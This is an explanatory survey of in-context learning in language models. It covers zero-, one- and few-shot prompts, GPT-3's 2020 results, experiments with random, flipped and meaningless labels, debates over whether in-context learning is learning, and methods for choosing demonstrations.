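# In-context learning in language models: demonstrations, chain-of-thought prompting and zero-shot reasoning prompts

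## Prompts, demonstrations and frozen weights

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its input, called the prompt, without any training or change to the model itself. The prompt may include a few solved examples. If it lists five English words with their French translations, followed by a sixth English word alone, a capable model will normally supply the French. A second technique, chain-of-thought prompting, has developed alongside this one since 2022. It uses the prompt to lead the model to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer.

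### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are whole words where the word is common and fragments where it is rare. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, might split "highest" into "high" and "est" (an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

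Many tasks can be framed as predicting the next token. To classify a sentence by sentiment, Jurafsky and Martin suggest ending the prompt with "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token.

The network that computes these probabilities is nearly always a transformer. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Inside each layer, units called attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores how relevant that position and the earlier ones are, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends the content of those positions in those proportions. A mask excludes later positions, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The layer then processes each position separately and passes on the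 results. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into the distribution over the next token. Because attention heads carry information forward from earlier positions, a solved example near the top of a prompt can affect an answer at the bottom.

The computations in the heads and layers depend on the weights, which are numbers set during training. During pretraining, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. After training, the weights are frozen. A prompt changes only the network's input and its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from that input.

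A base model has only been pretrained. It continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on instructions paired with good responses, so it tends to answer. A reasoning model has also been trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, with an automatic checker rewarding correct attempts. Reasoning models write at length before they answer; an early example was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. Most early experiments on in-context learning used base models, so these differences matter when applying their results to newer models.

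### One prompt, written three ways

Take the task of labelling film reviews. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the unsolved case:

```
Label each film review Positive or Negative.

Review: The jokes were older than the projector.
Sentiment:
```

A one-shot prompt adds one solved case:

```
Label each film review Positive or Negative.

Review: I laughed from start to finish.
Sentiment: Positive

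Review: The jokes were older than the projector.
Sentiment:
```

A few-shot prompt adds several, here three:

```
Label each film review Positive or Negative.

Review: I laughed from start to finish.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: A quiet film with a superb lead.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: The jokes were older than the projector.
Sentiment:
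```

Each solved review is a demonstration, or shot. The review at the end is the query. The wording and layout that stay the same from one review to the next ("Review:", "Sentiment:", the blank lines) make up the prompt template. A prompt with dozens to thousands of demonstrations is many-shot. The instruction at the top lists the permitted answers, but it is not a shot because it contains no solved review. Some older papers call any method that leaves the weights unchanged "zero-shot", and in that sense all three prompts above would be zero-shot.

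In symbols, let x₁ to xₖ be the demonstration inputs, y₁ to yₖ their outputs, xₖ₊₁ the query and θ the weights. The model draws its answer ŷ from

ŷ ~ p(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁; θ)

This is the formula in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), with the weights, θ, shown explicitly. For the few-shot prompt above, k is 3, x₁ is "I laughed from start to finish" and y₁ is "Positive". θ is the same whether k is 0, 3 or 1,000. If the probability of "Negative" for the last review rises from 0.6 without demonstrations to 0.9 with three, the model has improved at the task without any change to its weights. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) therefore describes the adaptation as happening entirely within a single forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. This is exact for a one-token answer. A longer answer takes one pass per token,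 and the demonstrations are available to the model in each pass.

Fine-tuning, the older way to fit a model to a task, changes the model's weights, θ. The developer collects labelled examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and continues training on them until the model answers queries well without demonstrations. The change lasts, so the examples never need to appear in a prompt. Instruction tuning is a kind of fine-tuning that the developer does once, for tasks in general. The adaptation from in-context learning lasts only as long as the prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model keeps nothing between calls, so a user who wants the same behaviour again must resend the demonstrations, and these must fit in the context window, the maximum length of text the model can process at once. However, the user needs only a few examples and no access to the weights. Which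 method gives better results depends on the task and the number of examples available, so it has to be measured.

### GPT-3 and the experiments of 2020

Until 2020, the usual method was to pretrain a model once and then fine-tune a copy for each task. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 had shown that a text prompt alone could specify a task, but it scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether larger models would do better. They trained eight models, from 125 million weights to 175 billion, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest, GPT-3, had 96 layers with 96 attention heads each. They also named the phenomenon in-context learning, and described it as an inner loop of learning that runs within a single sequence of text, with pretraining as the outer loop.

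For each test question, the researchers drew K demonstrations at random from the task's training set, put them before the question and ran the model without updating the weights. K was usually between 10 and 100, as many as would fit in a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always, so where the data allowed it they tried a few values of K on separate questions and kept the best. On multiple-choice tasks they compared the probabilities of the listed answers, mostly adjusted for length. They then repeated the tests with one demonstration and with none. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy, in per cent, on five of the tasks.

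| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: general-knowledge questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions: factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Removing random characters from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Winograd: what a pronoun refers to | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |

The gains from demonstrations vary widely. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 achieved most of its accuracy without any. On WebQuestions, which also tests factual knowledge, demonstrations nearly tripled its accuracy. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text, and that the demonstrations compensated for this.

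In the third and most telling task, the model received a string like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" and had to return "succession". Such strings are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, though the researchers could not rule it out. GPT-3 also processes text as word fragments, so it does not receive the letters directly. It almost never succeeded when given only an instruction, but succeeded two times in three after 100 demonstrations. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning at test time. On words spelled backwards, however, it scored below 1% with the same number of demonstrations.

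On LAMBADA, a single demonstration lowered accuracy. The test asks for the final word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that the sentence must end there, so a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations. In the one-shot and few-shot prompts, the researchers recast each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with a one-word answer. One example was too few to establish the pattern, but several were enough. The zero-shot prompt used a different layout, so the results compare formats as well as numbers of demonstrations. On Winograd, demonstrations made no clear difference. On a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 demonstrations, about what guessing would give.

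Larger models knew more and also made better use of demonstrations. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy often widened as the models grew. In the LAMBADA tests, fill-in-the-blank demonstrations lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by about 10%. Few-shot GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, while the next largest model, with 13 billion weights, was right about half the time. Memorised sums cannot explain much of this accuracy, because the researchers found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit test additions in the training data, and GPT-3 solved 80.2% of such problems.

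Few-shot GPT-3 had mixed results against fine-tuned systems. It set a new best on TriviaQA among models that answer from memory alone, but fell well short on many other tests. Those scores are now out of date, as are some of the conditions behind them. Jurafsky and Martin put current context windows at tens of thousands of tokens, which makes many-shot prompts possible. Instruction tuning has also made zero-shot prompts far more useful than they were for base models. According to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, a task description alone sometimes does nearly as well as a few-shot prompt, although adding demonstrations to it often helps further.

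### Three meanings of one term

Researchers use "in-context learning" for at least three different things, and a finding about one of them need not hold for another.

In the first sense, used in the 2020 experiments, in-context learning means that a model does a specific task better because its prompt contains demonstrations. Researchers measure it by comparing accuracy with and without the demonstrations.

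The second concerns text in general. Tokens late in a document are easier to predict than tokens near the start because more text precedes them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured this with a score based on the model's loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A loss of 2.4 at the 50th token and 2.0 at the 500th gives a score of −0.4, and a more negative score means more in-context learning. They needed a measure that did not depend on a choice of task because they were studying induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. They acknowledge that the score cannot isolate any particular behaviour. For instance, once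 a novel has named its detective, the name becomes easier to predict and the loss falls, even though the text has not demonstrated a task.

The third sense is the widest. Lampinen and colleagues count any case in which earlier context gives more than trivial help with later predictions. Their test is whether the best possible predictor with access to everything so far beats the best possible predictor that has only the current item and its position in the sequence. Tasks that pass include following an instruction, continuing a series of measurements, and working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". On this view, few-shot prompting is a narrow special case in which a series of parallel input-output pairs establishes how outputs relate to inputs.

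The zero-shot film-review prompt involves in-context learning in the third sense, since the instruction shapes the answer, but not in the first. The few-shot version involves both if the three labelled reviews improve the answers. All the film-review prompts are far too short for the score at the 500th token to apply. A harder case is a prompt that lists problems without their solutions, which can also raise accuracy. It contains no demonstrations because it has no outputs, so it involves in-context learning only in the third sense. From here on, "in-context learning" has the first meaning unless otherwise stated.

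Research since 2020 has focused on two questions. The first is what demonstrations do. The character-removal result suggests that GPT-3 learned a rule from its prompt, while in the LAMBADA result the demonstrations seem to have shown the model which format to use for a task it could already do. Brown and colleagues deliberately left this question open, using terms meant to cover both learning a new task and recognising one from training.

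The other question is how written reasoning affects a model's answers. In the arithmetic tests, GPT-3 had to answer directly, without showing any working, and it got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. Researchers later found that models solve many more multi-step problems when the prompt shows or requests the working. They still disagree about why this happens, how large the gain is, and whether the written working is what produces the answer.

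## What a demonstration tells the model

A solved film review carries several kinds of information at once. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separate four. For "Review: I laughed from start to finish. Sentiment: Positive" and a few more like it, they would be:

- the set of labels: the answer is "Positive" or "Negative", as opposed to "good" or "bad" or a score out of ten;
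- the kind of input: short film reviews in everyday English;
- the format: a review, then one word after "Sentiment:";
- the input-output rule: praise goes with "Positive" and complaint with "Negative".

Only the rule depends on which label is paired with which review, so shuffling the labels among the reviews would preserve the label set, the kind of input and the format. Most experiments on what demonstrations do use some variation of this shuffle.

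### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two things a model might be doing. Task recognition means using the demonstrations to identify a task the model already knows from training, and then applying that knowledge to the query. Task learning means picking up an input-output rule that training did not supply. In the notation used above for prompts, a model that only recognises tasks satisfies

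p(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁) = p(y | {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ}, xₖ₊₁)

The left side pairs each input with its output, while the right side puts the inputs and outputs in two separate groups, without showing which output belongs to which input. If the two sides are equal, the pairing has no effect on the answer.

The equation and the definition do not quite match. Suppose a prompt lists sentences, each followed by "Yes" or "No". The labels might mark whether each sentence is true or whether it is grammatical. A model may know both tasks from training but be able to identify the right one only from how the sentences and labels are paired. Its use of the pairing violates the equation, even though it has only identified a familiar task. Sensitivity to the pairing is therefore necessary for task learning but not sufficient to prove it.

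Researchers tell the two apart by changing the labels. The table shows the four versions they use, applied to two of the film reviews.

| Labels in the prompt | "I laughed from start to finish" | "Two hours I will never get back" | What the model's answers reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Positive | Negative | Little: recognition and learning give the same answer |
| Random | Either, by coin toss | Either, by coin toss | How far recognition gets by itself |
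| Flipped | Negative | Positive | Which one wins when they conflict |
| Meaningless | Foo | Bar | Whether the model can learn which word goes with which kind of review |

### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested random labels on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights. They scored each model in two ways, so their paper counts twelve models. Direct scoring compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, while channel scoring compares the probabilities of the input given each label. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt, but tested GPT-3 and one other large model on only six of the datasets.

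Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In some set-ups, demonstrations kept most of their benefit even when every label was wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Changing other parts of the demonstrations lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under direct scoring, but hardly at all under channel scoring, where the model never has to produce a label. The format mattered too, since even random words as labels worked significantly better than inputs with no labels. The researchers concluded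 that models already had the input-output rule from training and used the demonstrations mainly to learn the labels, the kind of text and the layout.

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages obscured large differences between tasks. They corrupted a growing share of the labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the accuracy. The slope, which they call sensitivity, averaged 0.309 in their main set-up, so each additional 1% of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. On one hate-speech dataset the slope was 0.815, and GPT-J scored up to 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. That drop leaves accuracy at 20% or less, so GPT-J cannot have been ignoring the labels. It may have followed the wrong rule or repeated whichever wrong label was most common.

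They also measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from correct labels:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

If a model scores 50% with no demonstrations, 60% with randomly labelled ones and 80% with correctly labelled ones, random labels remove 20 of the 30 points gained from correct demonstrations, a ratio of two thirds. This ratio varied widely from task to task.

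Part of the disagreement came from differences in method. Yoo and colleagues compared channel scoring on five datasets with direct scoring on all 17, and found that channel scoring made models less sensitive to labels. More importantly, the tasks with sensitivity below 0.1 were mostly ones the models could hardly do. Wrong labels can't lower the accuracy of a model that is already guessing, so some of the apparent insensitivity to labels was a floor effect.

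### Flipped and meaningless labels

Flipped labels make a sharper test than random ones because they give the model a consistent rule to learn, one that contradicts its prior knowledge. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested five model families on flipped labels, with 16 demonstrations per class. They kept the original labels on the test questions, so a model that followed the flipped demonstrations perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored them would score as usual.

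Flipping the labels in the demonstrations barely affected small models. The accuracy of the large text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Google's PaLM base models fell as low as 31%. GPT-3 fell to about guessing level at every size and never clearly below it. The researchers took this as evidence that the ability to override prior knowledge appears with scale. But they grouped even the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 with the small models because of how it behaved, so for that family the reasoning is close to circular. PaLM is better evidence, because its three sizes had the same training data and procedure.

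When the labels were "Foo" and "Bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored at about chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights and well above it with 540 billion. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored above 80% on the same task, while two other models in the Codex family were near chance.

Instruction tuning made models better at learning new labels but worse at overriding the usual meanings of familiar ones. The tuned version of the smallest PaLM beat the base version by 9.6 points on meaningless labels. But when the labels were flipped, none of the tuned PaLM models scored below guessing, as a model that followed the flipped labels would. Training on tasks with ordinary labels had apparently strengthened the link between "Positive" and praise. Further training can weaken that link. *Symbol tuning improves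 in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that fine-tuning on demonstrations with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels to roughly the level of the base models or above it, although the tuning data contained no flipped labels.

Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and meaningless labels on 16 classification datasets, using three families of base models: GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. They used random labels to measure recognition and meaningless ones, such as numbers reassigned at random for every prompt, to measure learning. Models of all sizes showed recognition. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight randomly labelled demonstrations, and larger models and longer prompts added little. With meaningless labels, only large models kept improving as they received more demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations,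 the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight OPT did as well with numbers as with correct labels in real words. The improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

So the same GPT-3 that never followed flipped labels could learn meaningless ones. These results are consistent because a meaningless label needs only a new association, while a flipped label must also override an old association. They also explain most of the disagreement over random labels. Min and colleagues worked mostly with models of 13 billion weights or fewer, and demonstrations help models of that size almost entirely by letting them recognize the task.

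However, large models may learn rather little from meaningless labels. A model that sorts reviews under "0" and "1" can already tell praise from complaint, and the prompt only shows which label goes with which. Pan and colleagues concede that matching patterns back to familiar concepts could count as an advanced form of recognition. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, a paper at the ICLR conference in 2025, reports that a GPT-2 model trained on synthetic mathematical functions struggled with functions outside the family it had trained on, and that models learned abstract labels only when the data otherwise resembled their training data. These results suggest that tests with abstract labels reveal little about whether a model can learn a new task.

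Tests on newer models have given similar results. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that, with 16 demonstrations, larger models were affected more by flipped labels, in both base and chat versions. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, and none ever learned the inverted meaning. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting did badly on a navigation puzzle with "Yes" and "No" reversed, and fine-tuning did much better. All of these tests predate the frontier models of 2026. Recognizing a familiar task and learning a new one may also interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during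 pretraining, and that models in which they competed more did worse at in-context learning.

### Is it learning?

Some researchers hold that in-context learning is learning in name only. The case has four premises.

1. *Learning leaves a lasting change in the learner, and a prompt leaves none.* The reply is that this settles the matter by definition. Some psychological theories do require a learner to store knowledge and retrieve it later, and by their standard in-context learning fails. The mathematical theory of learning asks only how well the learner handles new cases after seeing examples. As de Wynter argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), it does not restrict how the learner does so.

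2. *A learner must use the pairing of inputs and outputs, and models do almost as well with random labels.* This holds for averages over older and mostly small models. It does not hold for text-davinci-002, whose accuracy could not have fallen to 22.5% if the pairing had no effect.

3. *Demonstrations only select a task that training had already supplied.* Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, give this premise some mathematical support. They prove that if pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can pick one up efficiently from its prompt, and their analysis makes this more a matter of identifying the task than of learning it. But learning theory describes every learner as choosing a hypothesis from some stock of them. A decision-tree program can only ever produce decision trees, and nobody denies that it learns. The real disagreement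 is over how large a language model's stock is, and whether it holds anything that the training text did not.

4. *Learning carries over to inputs unlike the examples, and in-context learning does not.* The usual mathematical definition is less demanding: it draws the new inputs from the same source as the examples. A learner could satisfy it and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. How badly language models fail there is a matter for experiment.

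De Wynter ran that experiment on a large scale, starting from a version of the standard definition, known as probably approximately correct learning. A learner f has learned a task if

Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where E is a set of new inputs, error is the share of them that f gets wrong, and ε and δ are both below one half. In words, f will very probably make few mistakes. De Wynter requires this whatever distribution the new inputs come from, which is stricter than the usual version. A language model with demonstrations in its prompt can take the place of f, so in-context learning qualifies as a kind of learning. Whether a given model meets the bound on a given task is a separate question.

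The study used nine tasks built from artificial strings, so that memory of ordinary text would not help. In eight of them the model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a string of binary digits had an even number of zeros, whether a string contained "abcabb", or whether a sequence of moves led through a maze. In the ninth it gave the final balance of a vending machine. The test inputs had five degrees of shift from the source of the demonstrations, and on some tasks the shift also made the strings several times longer. De Wynter gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 between 0 and 100 demonstrations under several styles of prompt, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each. About 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned the rule would score about 95%.

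The best accuracy, averaged over the four models, was 94% for finding "abcabb", 80% for counting zeros and 63% for checking a path through a maze. It was 16% for the vending-machine sum, where more demonstrations hardly helped. The best average for recognising a reversed string was 61%, but this covers fewer than four models because some ran out of tokens. Most of the best averages came from prompts with 50 to 100 demonstrations, far more than a typical few-shot prompt contains.

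Some of the improvement came from the model learning the answer format rather than the task. In one maze task with yes-or-no questions, accuracy on prompts without instructions rose from 9% with two demonstrations to 77% with a hundred. Random guessing would score far higher than 9%. The score was that low because de Wynter counted any reply in the wrong format as an error, and two demonstrations were often too few to establish the format.

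Accuracy fell as the test inputs moved further from the demonstrations, and it fell most with chain-of-thought prompts. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust kind. The evidence for fragility is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the average declines were slight and, for chain-of-thought prompts, smaller than the variation. The simple machine-learning programs used for comparison also did worse under shift on every task but one. They beat the language models' best averages on three of the five tasks where de Wynter ran them, but they had trained on 2,000 examples, while a prompt contained at most 100.

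The models' uneven scores are the better evidence of weakness. A very simple kind of machine can both find "abcabb" and check a path through a maze, but the models' scores on these two tasks differed by 31 points. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model. De Wynter expects reasoning models to score higher but show the same inconsistency.

### More than memory, less than an algorithm

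In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested whether in-context learning is only memorisation. They gave prompts made of random tokens, in sequences that no training text could plausibly contain, to several Llama models and to the Pythia family of base models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion weights. In the simplest task, a short random sequence appears once, some unrelated tokens follow, and then the sequence begins again and the model has to complete it. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights succeeded at least 93% of the time, so in-context learning cannot consist only of recalling training text.

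Accuracy dropped as tokens became rarer, although a rule such as "find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next" should work equally well for any token. The correlation was about −0.7 or stronger in the larger models, and the gap between common and rare tokens levelled off with further training but did not close. The researchers estimated how common each token was from its place in the tokenizer's list, since tokenizers add the most frequent fragments first. Rare tokens may be harder for a network to represent at all, in which case the problem would be in reading the input, not in applying the rule.

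A second task avoids that objection. Each demonstration shows four random tokens followed by a copy of one of them, always from the same position, and the model has to return the token in that position from a new set of four. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model was right 78% of the time for the first position and 90% for the last, but only 22% for the second and 30% for the third. A program that counted positions would be equally accurate on all four. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is a real ability to generalise, but that it is statistical and remains tied to the training data.

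### Three hard cases

In a flipped sentiment prompt, every favourable review is labelled "Negative" and every complaint "Positive". If the model then answers "Negative" for a new complaint, it has recognised the task without using the demonstrated pairing of reviews and labels. If it answers "Positive", it has followed a rule that contradicts its training, which is task learning by definition. The model learns very little, though, because it can already sort the reviews and only has to swap the two labels.

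An invented rule requires more of the model. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) includes a single exchange with ChatGPT. Given "Cat → 10, Fish → 25" and asked for "Bird", the chatbot replied that infinitely many rules fit the two examples. After two more, "Deer → 17" and "Dog → 13", it proposed multiplying the number of letters by the alphabet position of the first letter and adding one. Cat gives 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, and Bird gives 4 × 2 + 1 = 9. Infinitely many rules fit four examples too, so the model's preference for a simple one must have come from training. One exchange is weak evidence, but this is task learning, since the rule had probably never been published, even though counting letters, knowing the alphabet and multiplying are all familiar skills.

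That makes the invented rule a composite, and composites don't fit neatly into either category. Other examples are "dog → CHIEN, cat → CHAT, house →", which combines translation into French with capital letters, and addition problems in which every answer is one too high. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sets out three hypotheses relevant to such cases. A model might only select among tasks that occurred in its training text, in which case it would fail unless the combination itself had occurred there. It might have a general ability to learn new tasks. Or it might select among combinations of simpler tasks from training, which would let it handle "CHIEN" even if only the combination was new. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) defends a version of the last idea, in which models recombine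 operations that occur in natural language. Consistent with this, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that across four model families, the ability to do a composite task usually appeared during pretraining after the ability to do its parts.

The composition hypothesis explains how a model can do something new without learning anything from scratch. It also makes the distinction between recognition and learning depend partly on how finely a rule is divided, since almost any rule is a combination of known ones if the pieces are small enough.

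### Predicting without stating the rule

A model that has worked out a composite rule from its demonstrations ought to be able to state it. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, tested this on 48 artificial rules whose parts they could check separately. Each input had seven or eight attributes, which could be low, medium or high, and each rule used only some of them. A rule might require one attribute to be high and another to be low, accept either condition, or require a minimum number of conditions to hold. The prompts contained 100 or 200 labelled examples, and the researchers had checked that these were enough to identify exactly one rule. The four instruction-tuned models had 24 to 72 billion weights and included Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

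The models labeled new cases correctly 67% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but almost never stated the rule correctly when asked. Applying their stated rules to the same cases gave an accuracy of only 50% to 63%, and between 32% and 39% of the correct predictions became wrong.

No model named exactly the right set of attributes. On average, the models listed about seven, nearly all the attributes available, when the rule used at most four. They also tended to accept too many levels of an attribute and to set the required number of conditions too high. They were best at identifying which levels counted for an attribute they had correctly named, at least when every condition had to hold. They were right 38% to 71% of the time with those rules and 5% to 24% of the time with either-or rules.

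Supplying one missing part seldom helped. Models told which attributes mattered recovered 19% to 84% of the rules in which every condition had to hold, and none of the other rules. When they were given both the attributes and the right levels, recovery rose to between 81% and 100% for the all-conditions and either-or rules. Adding one unnecessary level to each attribute undid much of the gain, with recovery of either-or rules falling to between 0% and 38%.

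Two explanations fit these results. The models may label a new case by its resemblance to the demonstrations, without using a rule, or they may compute something close to the rule but be unable to state it. The experiment compared only what the models wrote, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Fine-tuning showed that stating rules and labelling new cases are separable skills. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model only to state rules, the share it stated correctly rose from zero to 96%, while its accuracy at labelling new cases fell from 64% to 50%, no better than guessing. Training on both tasks together brought both scores to at least 97%.

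## Which demonstrations to choose, and how many

Brown and colleagues chose GPT-3's demonstrations at random, but which ones are drawn can affect results considerably. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, tried five random sets on a film-review sentiment test. GPT-3 scored between 93.9% and 95.8% with four of them and 86.9% with the fifth.

Trying every prompt is not feasible. A pool of 1,000 labelled examples yields about 994 billion sequences of four, and the best sequence for one query may fail on the next. Selection methods therefore rely on a quickly computed estimate of whether a demonstration will help.

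### Retrieving the nearest examples

The most common sign is resemblance to the query. The method of Liu and colleagues has four steps:

1. A sentence encoder, a smaller neural network, turns every input in the pool into a vector, a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors.
2. The same encoder turns the query into a vector.
3. A program scores each pool example by how close its vector lies to the query's, either by straight-line distance or by the angle between the two.
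4. The program puts the k closest examples, with their outputs, into the prompt, followed by the query.

Step 1 happens once. The other steps run for every query, so each query gets its own prompt.

In a preliminary test, GPT-3 answered 46% of 100 factual questions correctly when each came with the 10 nearest examples in the pool, and 31% when each came with the 10 farthest. The table shows the full tests, which used two versions of the encoder: RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, and the same network after further training to judge how sentences relate in meaning.

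| Task | Demonstrations | Random | Nearest, general encoder | Nearest, further-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| WebQuestions (% correct) | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 |
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |
| Film-review sentiment (% correct) | 3 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 |
| Describing a table in words (overlap with a reference text) | 2 | 28.4 | 40.3 | 38.1 |

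Retrieving demonstrations beat choosing them at random everywhere except on TriviaQA with the general encoder. The encoder's further training improved results on question answering but slightly hurt them on the other two tasks, so the measure of similarity has to suit the task. With retrieval, accuracy on Natural Questions rose as the pool grew from 1,000 to 70,000 examples, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a close match. With random choice, accuracy barely improved.

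Two of the researchers' examples suggest why neighbours help. Asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, GPT-3 answered Athens after random demonstrations. It gave the expected answer, Olympia, after other questions about Zeus, one of which mentioned a statue at Olympia. Asked "Where did the Dewey decimal system come from?", it answered the Library of Congress after random demonstrations, and Melvil Dewey after questions about the origins of other names and inventions. The Zeus demonstrations supplied a fact, and the Dewey ones showed what kind of answer the question called for. Neither is task learning as defined in the previous section.

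A retrieved example might also contain the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this by predicting each answer from a vote among the retrieved examples' answers, without GPT-3. The vote scored 24.0% on Natural Questions, compared with 40.0% when they used GPT-3, and 50.2% on film reviews, which is no better than guessing. But when they first trained the encoder on film-review sentiment, the vote scored 92.5% on film reviews and GPT-3 raised this only to 93.4%, so nearly all of the accuracy came from the encoder.

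A demonstration's similarity to the input is only a proxy for whether it helps the model answer correctly. In *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) used a language model to score candidate demonstrations by how probable each made the correct output, then trained a small retriever to prefer the high-scoring ones. This substantially improved results on three difficult tasks.

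### Coverage and diversity

The examples nearest to a query tend to resemble one another. For the review "Superb acting, but the plot falls apart in the second half", the four nearest reviews might all praise the acting. The prompt would then contain four similar examples labelled "Positive" and none about plots. A coverage method chooses demonstrations as a set. For instance, it might divide the query into parts, take the example that matches the most parts, and then take the example that matches the most of the remaining parts. A diversity method lowers a candidate's score if it resembles the examples already chosen.

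*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which diverse or representative examples beat random ones, and two coverage studies from 2023 which suggest that a demonstration's value depends on the make-up of the whole set.

The demonstrations should also cover the labels, but a short prompt can't do this when there are many. Banking77, a benchmark of bank customers' messages, has 77 categories. In *You Only Edit Once*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B up to four demonstrations from it. The model scored 7.6% with four random demonstrations and 91.6% with the four nearest to the message being classified. Four random demonstrations will seldom include the right category, while the nearest messages probably belong to it. Similarity matters most when there are many labels and the prompt is short. With two or three labels, any small balanced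 set covers them all.

### Predicting which prompts will work

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, trained small networks to predict whether a given set of demonstrations would work for a given query, instead of searching for the best set. Making this prediction takes far less compute than running the language model on the set.

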